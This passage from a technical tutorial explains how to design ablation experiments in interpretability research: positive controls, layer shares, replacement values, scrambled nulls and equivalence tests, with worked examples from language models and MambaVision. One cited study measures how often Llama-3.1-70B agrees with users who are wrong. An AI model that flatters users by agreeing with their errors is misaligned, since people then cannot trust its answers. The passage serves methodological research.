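An ablation's effect can depend heavily on which tokens it covers. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the model added and subtracted clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activations repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt tokens, but only 6% when done at the answer tokens. Ablating this head only at the answer tokens would therefore probably have had little effect. A whole-layer ablation at every token could still have produced a large drop, which would have hidden the mistake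 of ablating the head at the wrong tokens.

The value used to replace a component's output can determine whether an ablation has an effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) replaced the outputs of 57 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B and measured how often the model agreed with users who were wrong. When the replacements were averages, the rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. When they were zeros, it fell by 61 points. Zeroing a whole layer would not validate the first result, because it would not show that inserting averages can change the rate. The choice matters less in other cases. Khan and colleagues removed ten heads from a different model both ways and got 66.9% and 65.0% on the same measure.

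The control also has to use the same metric as the main experiment. If ablating the layer makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, that doesn't show that ablation can lower its accuracy on the task.

The researcher should also choose the pass threshold beforehand, because a middling result is easy to interpret as either a pass or a failure. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, for example, the main test model has eight layers of 16 heads, and zeroing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.826. With 2,000 test examples, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.008. A researcher who wants to believe her null result will be tempted to count this drop of 0.017 as a pass.

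There is no agreed threshold for the size of the whole-layer effect, but it should be at least several times the combined numerical and sampling noise. A stricter rule would require the score to fall at least halfway to the score of a model that cannot do the task.

Quirke sets conditions of this kind in advance for a steering experiment. The unaltered model must answer enough items correctly, and a sanity check that changes the prompt itself must pass. At least one steering strength must measurably change the output while preserving answers it shouldn't affect. If a run meets these conditions, a result of zero counts as limited evidence against an effect. If it doesn't, as happened with a test on Llama, it counts as no evidence either way.

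### The layer share

Once the whole-layer ablation has passed, the researcher can compare the target with it. Write *E*(*C*) for the effect of ablating a set of heads *C*, and *E*(*L*) for the effect of ablating every head in the layer. The layer share is

$$\text{share}(C) = \frac{E(C)}{E(L)}$$

The earlier results for head 3 came from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which includes all the runs needed for this calculation. Its 51-million-parameter model reads a short text containing one of 512 code words and must later supply that word. The experimenter picked heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer before ablating anything, because their outputs had begun to vary much more between prompts during training. These are the results after 4,000 training steps, with the effects and shares calculated from the preprint's accuracies.

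| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy | Effect | Layer share | Loss on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.843 | | | 1.706 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 2% | 1.712 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 5% | 1.740 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 10% | 1.715 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 35% | 1.725 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 | 97% | 1.823 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 | 0.847 | −0.004 | −1% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 0.831 | 0.012 | 2% | 1.754 |
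| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 | 100% | 3.963 |

The whole-layer ablation clearly passes, so a null result in this layer does not come from a broken hook or a metric that can't change. The four candidates have a share of about 97%, compared with about 2% for the random set. One figure caption in the preprint gives accuracies of about 0.96 for the baseline and 0.20 for the four-head ablation, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. Accuracy stays above the 0.2% expected from guessing evenly among 512 words, which suggests that the rest of the model can still do something useful without the first layer's heads.

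The last column shows that ablating the whole layer also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss by 2.257. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the right next token falls from about 18% to about 2%. A model that damaged would probably fail at many tasks, so the drop in accuracy to 0.129 is weak evidence that this layer has a special role in finding code words. Ablating the four candidates lowers task accuracy almost as much but raises the loss by only 0.117. Ablating heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 raises the loss by nearly as much, 0.096, without harming task accuracy.

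*Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that the other 12 heads in the layer contribute essentially nothing to the task. The 97% share is consistent with that, although the experimenter did not ablate those 12 on their own. Results from the same model after 800 training steps are less consistent with it. At that point, ablating the four heads lowered accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396 and ablating all 16 lowered it to 0.135, so the drop from ablating the four was 69% of the drop from ablating all 16.

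The whole-layer ablation serves as a positive control because it shows that the score could fall, though the preprint never uses that term and calls it an "upper bound". The preprint gives its purpose as ruling out that the layer matters collectively while the chosen heads are "just along for the ride". The whole-layer ablation can't rule this out, because its effect would be just as large if that were true. The evidence against that explanation comes from the four-head ablation and the random sets.

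### Comparing the target with random sets

A share of 97% would be less impressive if most sets of four heads also had a high share. In a GPT-2-sized model from the same preprint, ablating six chosen heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 16.1% to 0.85%, and ablating every head in their three layers lowered it to zero, so the chosen heads' share was 95%. Ablating six random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy to 10.6%, a share of 34%. The chosen heads' effect was about 2.8 times as large as the random heads' effect, less than the factor of about four that the preprint gives.

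A single random set may also be unrepresentative. In Pythia 1B, which had a baseline accuracy of 4.05%, ablating the first random set raised accuracy to 36.05%. Accuracy averaged 8.02% over eight more draws, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further tests did not reveal a consistent cause. The preprint recommends at least five draws whenever a random set has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction. That seems too lenient for a claim about a null result, which requires knowing the usual spread even if the first draw looks normal.

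If the target makes up more than half of a layer's heads, a random set of the same size from that layer must include some of the target heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports how much its target and random sets overlap in this case, and adds sets of the same size drawn from heads outside the target in any layer.

### Why the share is not a true percentage

Heads' individual shares of the whole-layer effect often don't add up to their share as a group. The four candidates' individual shares sum to only 51%, but their share when ablated together is 97%. We therefore can't conclude from a small individual share, such as head 3's 2%, that a head is unimportant.

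*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Ablating eleven heads together lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of the same size, the two figures were about equal. Non-additivity may therefore be strongest in the groups that researchers most want to study. Huang avoided extra runs for the 1,000 random sets by averaging single-head effects already on file, but because effects don't always add up, such an average cannot replace an ablation of all five heads at once.

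Heads' separate effects can also add up to more than their joint effect. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets of particles. Ablating two of its first-layer heads separately gave effects that sum to 2.244, but ablating them together had an effect of only 0.732. At least one head must therefore have an effect of 1.122 or more when ablated alone, which is larger than the effect of ablating both. If these were the only heads in the layer, that head's share of the whole-layer effect would be above 150%.

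Papers use the word "redundancy" for two opposite patterns. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* it means that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, as when either of two heads can do a job alone, while in the jet-tagging paper it means that the joint effect falls short of that sum. Reporting the joint effect and the sum is clearer.

Effects with opposite signs can also make the whole-layer ablation fail in a layer that matters. Khan and colleagues studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. They moved every name onto another option's description, and on 320 questions the model followed the name instead of the description 66.9% of the time. When they stopped the model from reading the names in layer 16, that rate fell by 41.2 points. But when they ablated all 16 heads in that layer, it did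 not fall by even five points.

This is probably because heads in layer 16 read both the names and the descriptions. Judging by single-head ablations, the layer contains some of the heads that most strongly favour the name and some that most strongly oppose it. Ablating the whole layer removes both influences, which largely cancel. A researcher who used layer 16 as her positive control might have concluded that her code was broken.

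Finally, the share of the whole-layer effect becomes unstable when that effect is small. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also tests a harder version of the code-word task, with longer gaps and distracting words. After 4,000 steps, the unaltered model scored 0.221 on it, and the whole-layer effect was 0.089. Ablating the four candidates had an effect of 0.092, a share of 103%. Ablating heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 raised accuracy to 0.340, a share of −134%. After 800 steps, when the model still scored 0.939 and the whole-layer effect was 0.800, the share was 94% for the candidates and about 1% for heads 0, 1, 5 and 7.

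*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, also warns about ratios of ablation effects whose denominator is near zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses its own ratio only if the denominator's confidence interval excludes zero. That is a sensible minimum for the layer share too, but readers still need the two effects in their original units.

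### Faults that the check catches and misses

A large whole-layer effect shows that the hook runs, that editing this layer can affect the score, and that the score can fall. It provides little evidence about faults that concern a single head.

| Fault | Likely whole-layer effect | Does the check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hook never runs, or the model discards its edit | None | Yes |
| The edit has no route to the score | None | Yes |
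| The metric is already at its floor | None | Yes |
| The code ablates a different head in the same layer | Large | No |
| The code zeroes a slice of the projection's output | Large | No |
| The code edits a neighbouring layer | Often large | Only if that layer matters little |
| The edit misses some of the relevant tokens | Often large | Only if it misses nearly all of them |
| Accuracy is too coarse to register one head's effect | Large | No |
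| There are too few prompts to detect one head's effect | Large | No |

A whole-layer ablation is an even weaker check for a steering experiment. Ablation has no coefficient, so it cannot show whether a steering vector was long enough to have an effect.

The earlier formula shows why a whole-layer ablation misses the wrong-head faults. In it, the attention block's output *a* is the sum of one term *W*ₕ*c*ₕ for each head, plus the projection's constant, or bias, *b*. Correct code sets every *c*ₕ to zero, which leaves *a* = *b*. Code that wrongly edits the projection's output sets every slice of *a* to zero, which leaves *a* = 0. The two results differ only by *b*, which is the same for every prompt and token, and they are identical in models whose projection has no bias.

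Now suppose the code edits the right place but mixes up the labels, so that a request for head *h* ablates head π(*h*), where π is some reordering of the heads. A request for one head removes the wrong term from the sum. A request for all *H* heads removes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_{\pi(h)}\, c_{\pi(h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h c_h$$

because the two sums contain the same terms in a different order. The whole-layer result is then exactly correct, however badly the labels are scrambled.

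In the two-head example from the previous section, head 1 produces 2, head 2 produces 5, and the projection outputs their sum and difference. With an added bias of (0.5, 0.5), the normal output is (7.5, −2.5).

| Code | Output after a request for head 1 | Output after a request for both heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | (5.5, −4.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Labels swapped | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
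| Zeroes slices of the projection's output | (0, −2.5) | (0, 0) |

An off-by-one error is a likely cause of wrong labels. If every request ablates the next head instead, a request for the last head points past the end of the array. PyTorch treats this as an empty slice and raises no error, so the whole-layer ablation removes 15 of 16 heads and still has a large effect.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* places its hook before the projection, and separate evidence suggests that its head labels are right. At the position where the model has to supply the code word, the four candidate heads direct between 14% and 27% of their attention to the place where the word first appeared. No other head in the layer exceeds about 6%. These measurements don't depend on the ablation hook, so mislabelled ablations would be unlikely to pick out the same four heads.

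### When the whole-layer ablation has no effect

If the check fails, the researcher should first compare the model's logits with those from the baseline. If they are identical to the last digit, the edit never reached the output. In that case, she should count how often the hook ran, and check which layer and tokens it edited and where she measures the metric. If the logits have changed but the metric hasn't, the metric may be at its floor or too coarse, and she can try log-probabilities or easier prompts.

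A researcher can also run the same ablation call on another layer. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroing all 32 heads in the last two layers after 800 training steps left accuracy at 0.982, the same as the baseline to three decimal places. A hook that did nothing would give the same result. But zeroing the 16 heads of the first layer lowered accuracy to 0.135, and zeroing the last two layers after 10,000 steps lowered it from 0.995 to 0.941. So the hook probably worked in the first test too, and the model could do the task at step 800 without those 32 heads, either because they contributed little or because other parts compensated.

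A layer that works as a positive control in one model may not work in another. When the experimenter trained the same architecture from a different random seed, ablating four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Researchers' expectations about which layers matter are also unreliable. Khan and colleagues predicted that Laya would read option names in the first third of its layers, but found that it read them in the middle layers.

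If an ablation in another layer changes the score, the code and metric work for that layer, but this doesn't show that an edit in the original layer can change the score. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that zeroing MLP outputs in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, whereas doing so in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. The layer 8 result would be the same if the metric were computed from activations before layer 13, and then no edit in layers 13 to 15 could change the score.

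If none of this explains the failure, the null result for the single head should not count as evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) follows the same rule with a different positive control. For each of several hundred learned features tied to a word, the experimenters ablated a direction that should have hurt predictions of that word more than other predictions. In layer 8 of Pythia-410m, the opposite happened for 93% of the features. They therefore used the control only in the two settings where this rate was below 10%, both in the smaller Pythia-160m. In those two settings, the test they were evaluating detected the ablated direction for 79% and 100% of features. These rates probably overstate how well the test works, because the experimenters used the same score to choose the settings and to count the detections.

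## Separating lost computation from general damage

A large drop after a whole-layer ablation shows that the score can fall, but not why it fell. The ablation removes the layer's computation, but it also changes the residual stream, and any change of that size at that point might disrupt later layers. If replacing the layer's output with noise caused the same drop, the positive control would still rule out a hook that has no effect or a metric already at its floor. It would not show that the experiment can detect the loss of the computation under study, such as copying a name or adding two numbers.

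The damage from a disturbance can depend greatly on where it is applied. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing six random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by about 640,000. In a second model, the damage varied widely between random sets of layers because some included critical early layers.

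*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identifies a circuit for each of six tasks, meaning the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for that task. On five of the tasks, zeroing the circuit clearly did more harm than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But zeroing a different task's circuit did almost as much harm. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the other tasks' circuits, and with another method by 5.4 points more. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were far more specific to their tasks, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Whole MLP blocks probably perform computations that nearly every task needs, so ablating them lowers almost any score.

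Repairing the damage by restoring the component also doesn't establish whether the ablation removed a specific computation or caused general damage. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that were necessary for a task and whose restoration repaired the damage. Copying their activations into another prompt often failed to transfer the computation.

### Four replacement values

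Some of the general damage comes from the value that replaces the component's output. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component, so every ablation has to substitute some value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices with one of their own. In the table, *A*(*x*) is the component's output on input *x*, and *X*′ is another input drawn at random.

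| Ablation | Replacement for *A*(*x*) | What the researcher assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | Later layers treat zero as an absence of information |
| Mean | The average of *A*(*X*′) | The average is a typical value that carries no information about the task |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′) | Later layers can cope with information from the wrong input |
| Optimal | The constant *a*\* that minimises loss | The least harmful constant comes closest to pure removal |

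The optimal constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

where *M*(*X*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*ₐ(*X*, *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. There is no closed formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as if to a different input, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. None of the four methods' replacements depends on the current input, so all four delete the same information. Any damage that one of them does beyond that of the optimal constant must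 come from spoofing.

Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant does no more damage than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss with the component fixed at *a*. The optimal constant is the value of *a* that minimizes *g*. Zero ablation gives *g*(0), mean ablation gives *g* at the mean, and resampling gives an average of *g* over the values drawn. None of these can be below the minimum of *g*.

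On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage the older methods measured on this task was therefore spoofing. But the optimal constant is fitted to the task's prompts, so it can preserve whatever those prompts have in common.

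The proof implies that if zero ablation barely changes the model's predictions, as measured by this loss, optimal ablation cannot change them more, so too gentle a replacement cannot explain the null result. However, a large effect under zero ablation does not guarantee a large effect under optimal ablation.

The methods also disturb the network by different amounts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a mean μ and a variation δ(*x*) around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the variation. If *V* is the average squared length of δ(*x*), the average squared length of the change is

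$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + V \qquad \text{mean: } V \qquad \text{resample: } 2V$$

Resampling moves the output about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation because it removes one input's variation and adds another's. Zero ablation moves it even further if the head has a large constant output. If the mean is close to zero, zero and mean ablation have nearly the same effect. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found this for weights in Gemma-3-1B, where replacing them with the overall average of their matrix had almost the same effect as zeroing them.

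A smaller disturbance can be less informative than a larger one. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test because mean ablation lowered a score from about 60 to about 50 both for heads associated with reasoning and for a comparison set. Other replacement values can be more disruptive than zero. *Through the Looking Glass* kept one circuit intact and replaced everything else. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and in 3% with resampling, because zeroing also removed components that had counteracted that prediction.

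A scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, makes it easier to see what a replacement does to a particular signal. They pair each true statement with a false one that is otherwise the same. If *m* is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus its own, a replacement *v* has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

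A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far past the false statement's value. On the false statement the dose is +4, so zeroing exaggerates the neuron's normal signal fourfold. Replacing the neuron's value with its dataset mean removes the signal if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements. With three true statements for every false one, the mean is 4.5 and half the signal remains on true statements.

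### A finding that depended on the replacement

An experiment described on a research forum in 2026 shows how much the choice can matter. The experimenter trained a separate network to extract features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and picked a feature that was active when a word or phrase repeated. To find which attention head drove this feature, the experimenter ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences that each contained a repeated token.

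| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seemed to drive the feature under zero ablation, but mean ablation of head 3 slightly strengthened the feature. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method, so the mean-ablation code could produce an effect.

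The experimenter's explanation is that no head outputs exactly zero in normal operation, so later computation reacts unpredictably. That would make the 57% mostly spoofing. But the averages came from the same sequences, which all contained a repeat. If head 3 sends much the same signal whenever something repeats, its average may preserve part of that signal. Averaging over ordinary text instead would help tell these explanations apart. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

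Other results have been less sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the first MLP of GPT-2 small as the most important component for recalling facts whether components were zeroed, replaced with their means or replaced with values from other prompts. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. When the replacement is random, all the runs being compared should use the same draw, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Otherwise, the researcher may mistake a difference between draws for an effect.

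### Scrambling the perturbation

Changing the replacement value does not show how much of the damage any disturbance of the same size in the same place would cause. Kousar and Zia (2026) measured this directly in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose later stages use two kinds of block, called mixers, to pass information between parts of an image. The attention mixers work like attention blocks in a language model, while the Mamba mixers read the parts in sequence and update a running summary. Ablating an attention mixer replaces the output of all its heads at once, so it is a whole-layer ablation.

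For each mixer, Kousar and Zia replaced the output on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with its average over 256 images. If *x* is the normal output and *x̄* the average, this adds the change Δ = *x̄* − *x* to the residual stream. Their size-matched null keeps the normal output and adds a scrambled version of the same change. One version shuffles the channels, which are the numbers that represent each part of the image. Another flips the signs of about half the channels, chosen at random.

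For example, a change of (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0) after shuffling or (3, 0, 4) after sign-flipping. All three vectors have length 5 and enter the network at the same point, but the two scrambled ones no longer match what the mixer computed. Kousar and Zia averaged the damage over ten shuffles for each mixer, using the same shuffle for every image within a run.

Their content effect for block *b* is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points:

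$$C_b = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(i) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(i)\right]$$

Each **1** equals 1 if the model classifies image *i* correctly in that condition and 0 otherwise. We average the null over the shuffles. A positive *C* means the real ablation did more harm than a scrambled change of the same size.

The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has 12 mixers and an accuracy of 82.19%. The table numbers the mixers in order and gives the accuracy lost in percentage points.

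| Mixer | Type | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| 2 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 5 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| 6 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| 11 | Attention | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| 12 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.02 |

Scrambled changes at mixer 5 did at least as much damage as ablating it, so its rank as the most important block under the usual reading seems to reflect its position and the size of the change. Ablating either mixer 2 or mixer 6 changes the residual stream by about 19% of its size, yet the damage was 0.08 points at mixer 2 and 0.58 at mixer 6. The attention positions were more fragile, but the Mamba mixers always come first within a stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixer type from that of depth.

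Scrambling reproduced less than a fifth of the damage from ablating mixer 12, the only mixer whose ablation did significantly more harm than the shuffled null after correction for multiple tests.

Sign-flipped nulls gave nearly the same average content effect, −0.005 points. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation at seven mixers and less at none, which fits its larger disturbance. The choice of metric mattered more. Measured by the log-probability of the correct class, almost every mixer had a significant content effect, though none much above 0.1 nats. Measured by the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes, the effects nearly disappeared. Kousar and Zia conclude that the log-probabilities reflect changes in the model's confidence rather than in its ranking of the classes.

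The near-match also depends on the images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to them, ablating mixer 1 lowered performance by 4.07 points more than its null did.

### Checking that the comparison can find a difference

The match between real and scrambled damage would mean little if every network produced it. Kousar and Zia therefore ran the comparison on two positive controls, image classifiers that have attention but no Mamba mixers. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers it in stages, as MambaVision does.

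In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 9.66 points and the null a drop of 5.44, so the content effect was the difference, 4.2 points. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point. The real ablation did significantly more damage than the null in five of DeiT-Small's 12 layers and six of Swin-T's 12 blocks. The smallest of these significant effects were 0.24 points in DeiT-Small and 0.21 in Swin-T, so the controls show that the method can detect effects close in size to those in question in MambaVision.

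In two places in each of these models, the null did significantly more damage than the real ablation. The gap was largest in DeiT-Small's first layer, where the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small, which may do more harm than losing the layer's output. A large negative content effect therefore reflects the null more than the layer. This is less of a concern in MambaVision because shuffling and sign-flipping gave similar results there.

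A single shuffle can also mislead. Swin-T's first block had a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten.

### Equivalence tests

The average content effect in MambaVision-T was −0.016 points, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to +0.024. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence that the effect is negligible, because a non-significant result is easier to get with less data. With 500 images instead of 50,000, the interval would be about ten times as wide. It would probably still include zero, but it would also include effects as large as the average damage.

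In an equivalence test, a small sample makes it harder to show that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin *X* and treats any effect smaller than *X* in either direction as negligible. She then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects of −*X* or lower and one to rule out effects of +*X* or higher. If the data rule out both, she can call the effect equivalent to zero within that margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −*X* and +*X*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

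Kousar and Zia set *X* at 0.10 points. Their results include all four possible combinations of the ordinary test and the equivalence test.

| Content effect | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent to zero within 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaVision-T, average | −0.016 | −0.049 to +0.024 | −0.044 to +0.016 | No | Yes |
| MambaVision-B, average | +0.037 | +0.011 to +0.062 | +0.016 to +0.058 | Yes | Yes |
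| Swin-T, average | +0.071 | +0.012 to +0.129 | +0.02 to +0.12 | Yes | No |
| MambaVision-T, mixer 1 | +0.081 | −0.024 to +0.186 | about −0.01 to +0.17 | No | No |

The 90% interval for mixer 1 is estimated from its 95% interval. The effect for MambaVision-B, the largest of the three models, is probably real but too small to matter by this standard. The data for mixer 1 are inconclusive, and a researcher who looked only at significance would put mixer 1 in the same category as the first row.

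Equivalence on average does not mean that every block is equivalent. Eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks have significant content effects, but the model only just fails the test because positive and negative effects partly cancel. In MambaVision-T, only one of the 12 mixers has a 95% interval entirely inside the margin. The narrower 90% intervals might fit inside it for one or two more, but Kousar and Zia can defend only a claim about the average.

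The test also depends on a well-chosen margin. Kousar and Zia set theirs at 0.10 points after a pilot with one shuffle and before the runs with ten. They note that the damage from different shuffles of the same mixer typically spans about 0.17 points, so an effect below 0.10 is smaller than the gap between two equally valid nulls. This argument about precision is sensible, but 0.10 points is also 30% of the average damage, which many readers would not call negligible.

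*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences below 5 percentage points as negligible because a known gap between two groups of models was 30 to 48 points. It repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points, which is worthwhile because a small change in the margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they assign tokens to subnetworks. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The paper also tested a model with a different assignment method, and its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best standard variant, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The measurement could therefore detect a difference, but that difference may not exceed the 0.03 margin.

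A researcher who has no good reason to choose a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. For MambaVision-T, the smallest margin would be 0.044 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out but don't imply that the remaining effects are negligible.

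The same arithmetic applies to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Ablating head 3 in that paper lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on 2,000 examples. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is also about 1.2 points, and the 90% interval for the drop runs from −0.7 to +3.1 points. The drop is equivalent to zero within a margin of 5 points but not within a margin of 2. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also reports the effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 3.3 points for head 3.

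### Small damage makes equivalence easier

An absolute margin favours models that lose little when a block is ablated. Suppose a model loses 0.05 points when a block is ablated and nothing under that block's null. All the damage then depends on the block's content, but the content effect is only 0.05, well within a margin of 0.10. This is a serious problem for comparing MambaVision with its controls, because its three models lost only 0.34, 0.21 and 0.11 points on average when one block was ablated, compared with 1.66 for Swin-T and 2.10 for DeiT-Small.

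Kousar and Zia therefore also divide the content effects by the damage. For a model with *n* blocks, the square of their content share *R*, which is unrelated to the layer share, is

$$R^2 = \frac{\max(0,\, C_1^2 - v_1) + \dots + \max(0,\, C_n^2 - v_n)}{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

where *d* is the accuracy that a block's real ablation costs and *v* is the part of *C*² expected from sampling noise. If the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, *R* is 0. If the content effects are as large as the damage, it is 1.

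| Model | Average damage (points) | Content share *R* | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

By this measure MambaVision looks much like Swin-T. It differs in tolerating the loss of any one block unusually well. The contrast with DeiT-Small is also smaller than it appears, because *R* squares the content effects and so ignores their sign. About three quarters of DeiT-Small's total comes from its first layer, where the null was far more harmful than the real ablation. Without that layer, the published figures give an *R* of about 0.46.

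Kousar and Zia also tried a relative margin, which a model passes if *R* is below 0.5 with 95% confidence. MambaVision-T, MambaVision-B and Swin-T pass, while MambaVision-S and DeiT-Small fail. They chose this margin in response to reviewers, after seeing the main results, and call it descriptive only.

### Removing all blocks of one type

Across the three model sizes, ablating all blocks of one type together lowered the score by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects. In MambaVision-T, ablating the six Mamba mixers one at a time lowered the score by 1.06 points in total, while ablating them together lowered it by 3.90. For the six attention mixers, the drops were 2.96 and 20.58 points.

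Scrambled changes to the same six blocks did much less damage. Kousar and Zia first shuffled each block's changes separately, but if the blocks' changes point the same way and add up, separate shuffles also remove that alignment. They then used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves it.

| Blocks changed together | Real ablation | Separate shuffles | Shared shuffle | Real minus shared |
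| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six Mamba mixers | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Six attention mixers | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 | 12.77 |

Even against the stricter null, the scrambled changes reproduced only 46% of the damage for the Mamba mixers and 38% for the attention mixers, so more than half of each group's damage depended on what the blocks computed. The single-block results had shown almost no sign of this, probably because the remaining blocks could compensate for the loss of one. A researcher who uses either group as a positive control would still be wrong to attribute the whole drop to lost computation.

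For pairs of blocks, alignment explained most of the joint damage beyond the sum of their separate effects. Of the four pairs with the largest excess, only mixers 5 and 6 still did significantly more damage together than their nulls with a shared shuffle.

In a further experiment, Kousar and Zia tested how much a model relies on Mamba mixers adjusting updates to their running summary according to the input. They froze these adjustments at average values. MambaVision-T lost at most 0.23 points when they did this in any single mixer, and 1.14 points when they did it in all six at once. As a positive control, they ran the freezing code on a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero. The code can therefore remove the computation where a task depends on it, although this control used a different model and task.

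### Matching size in language models

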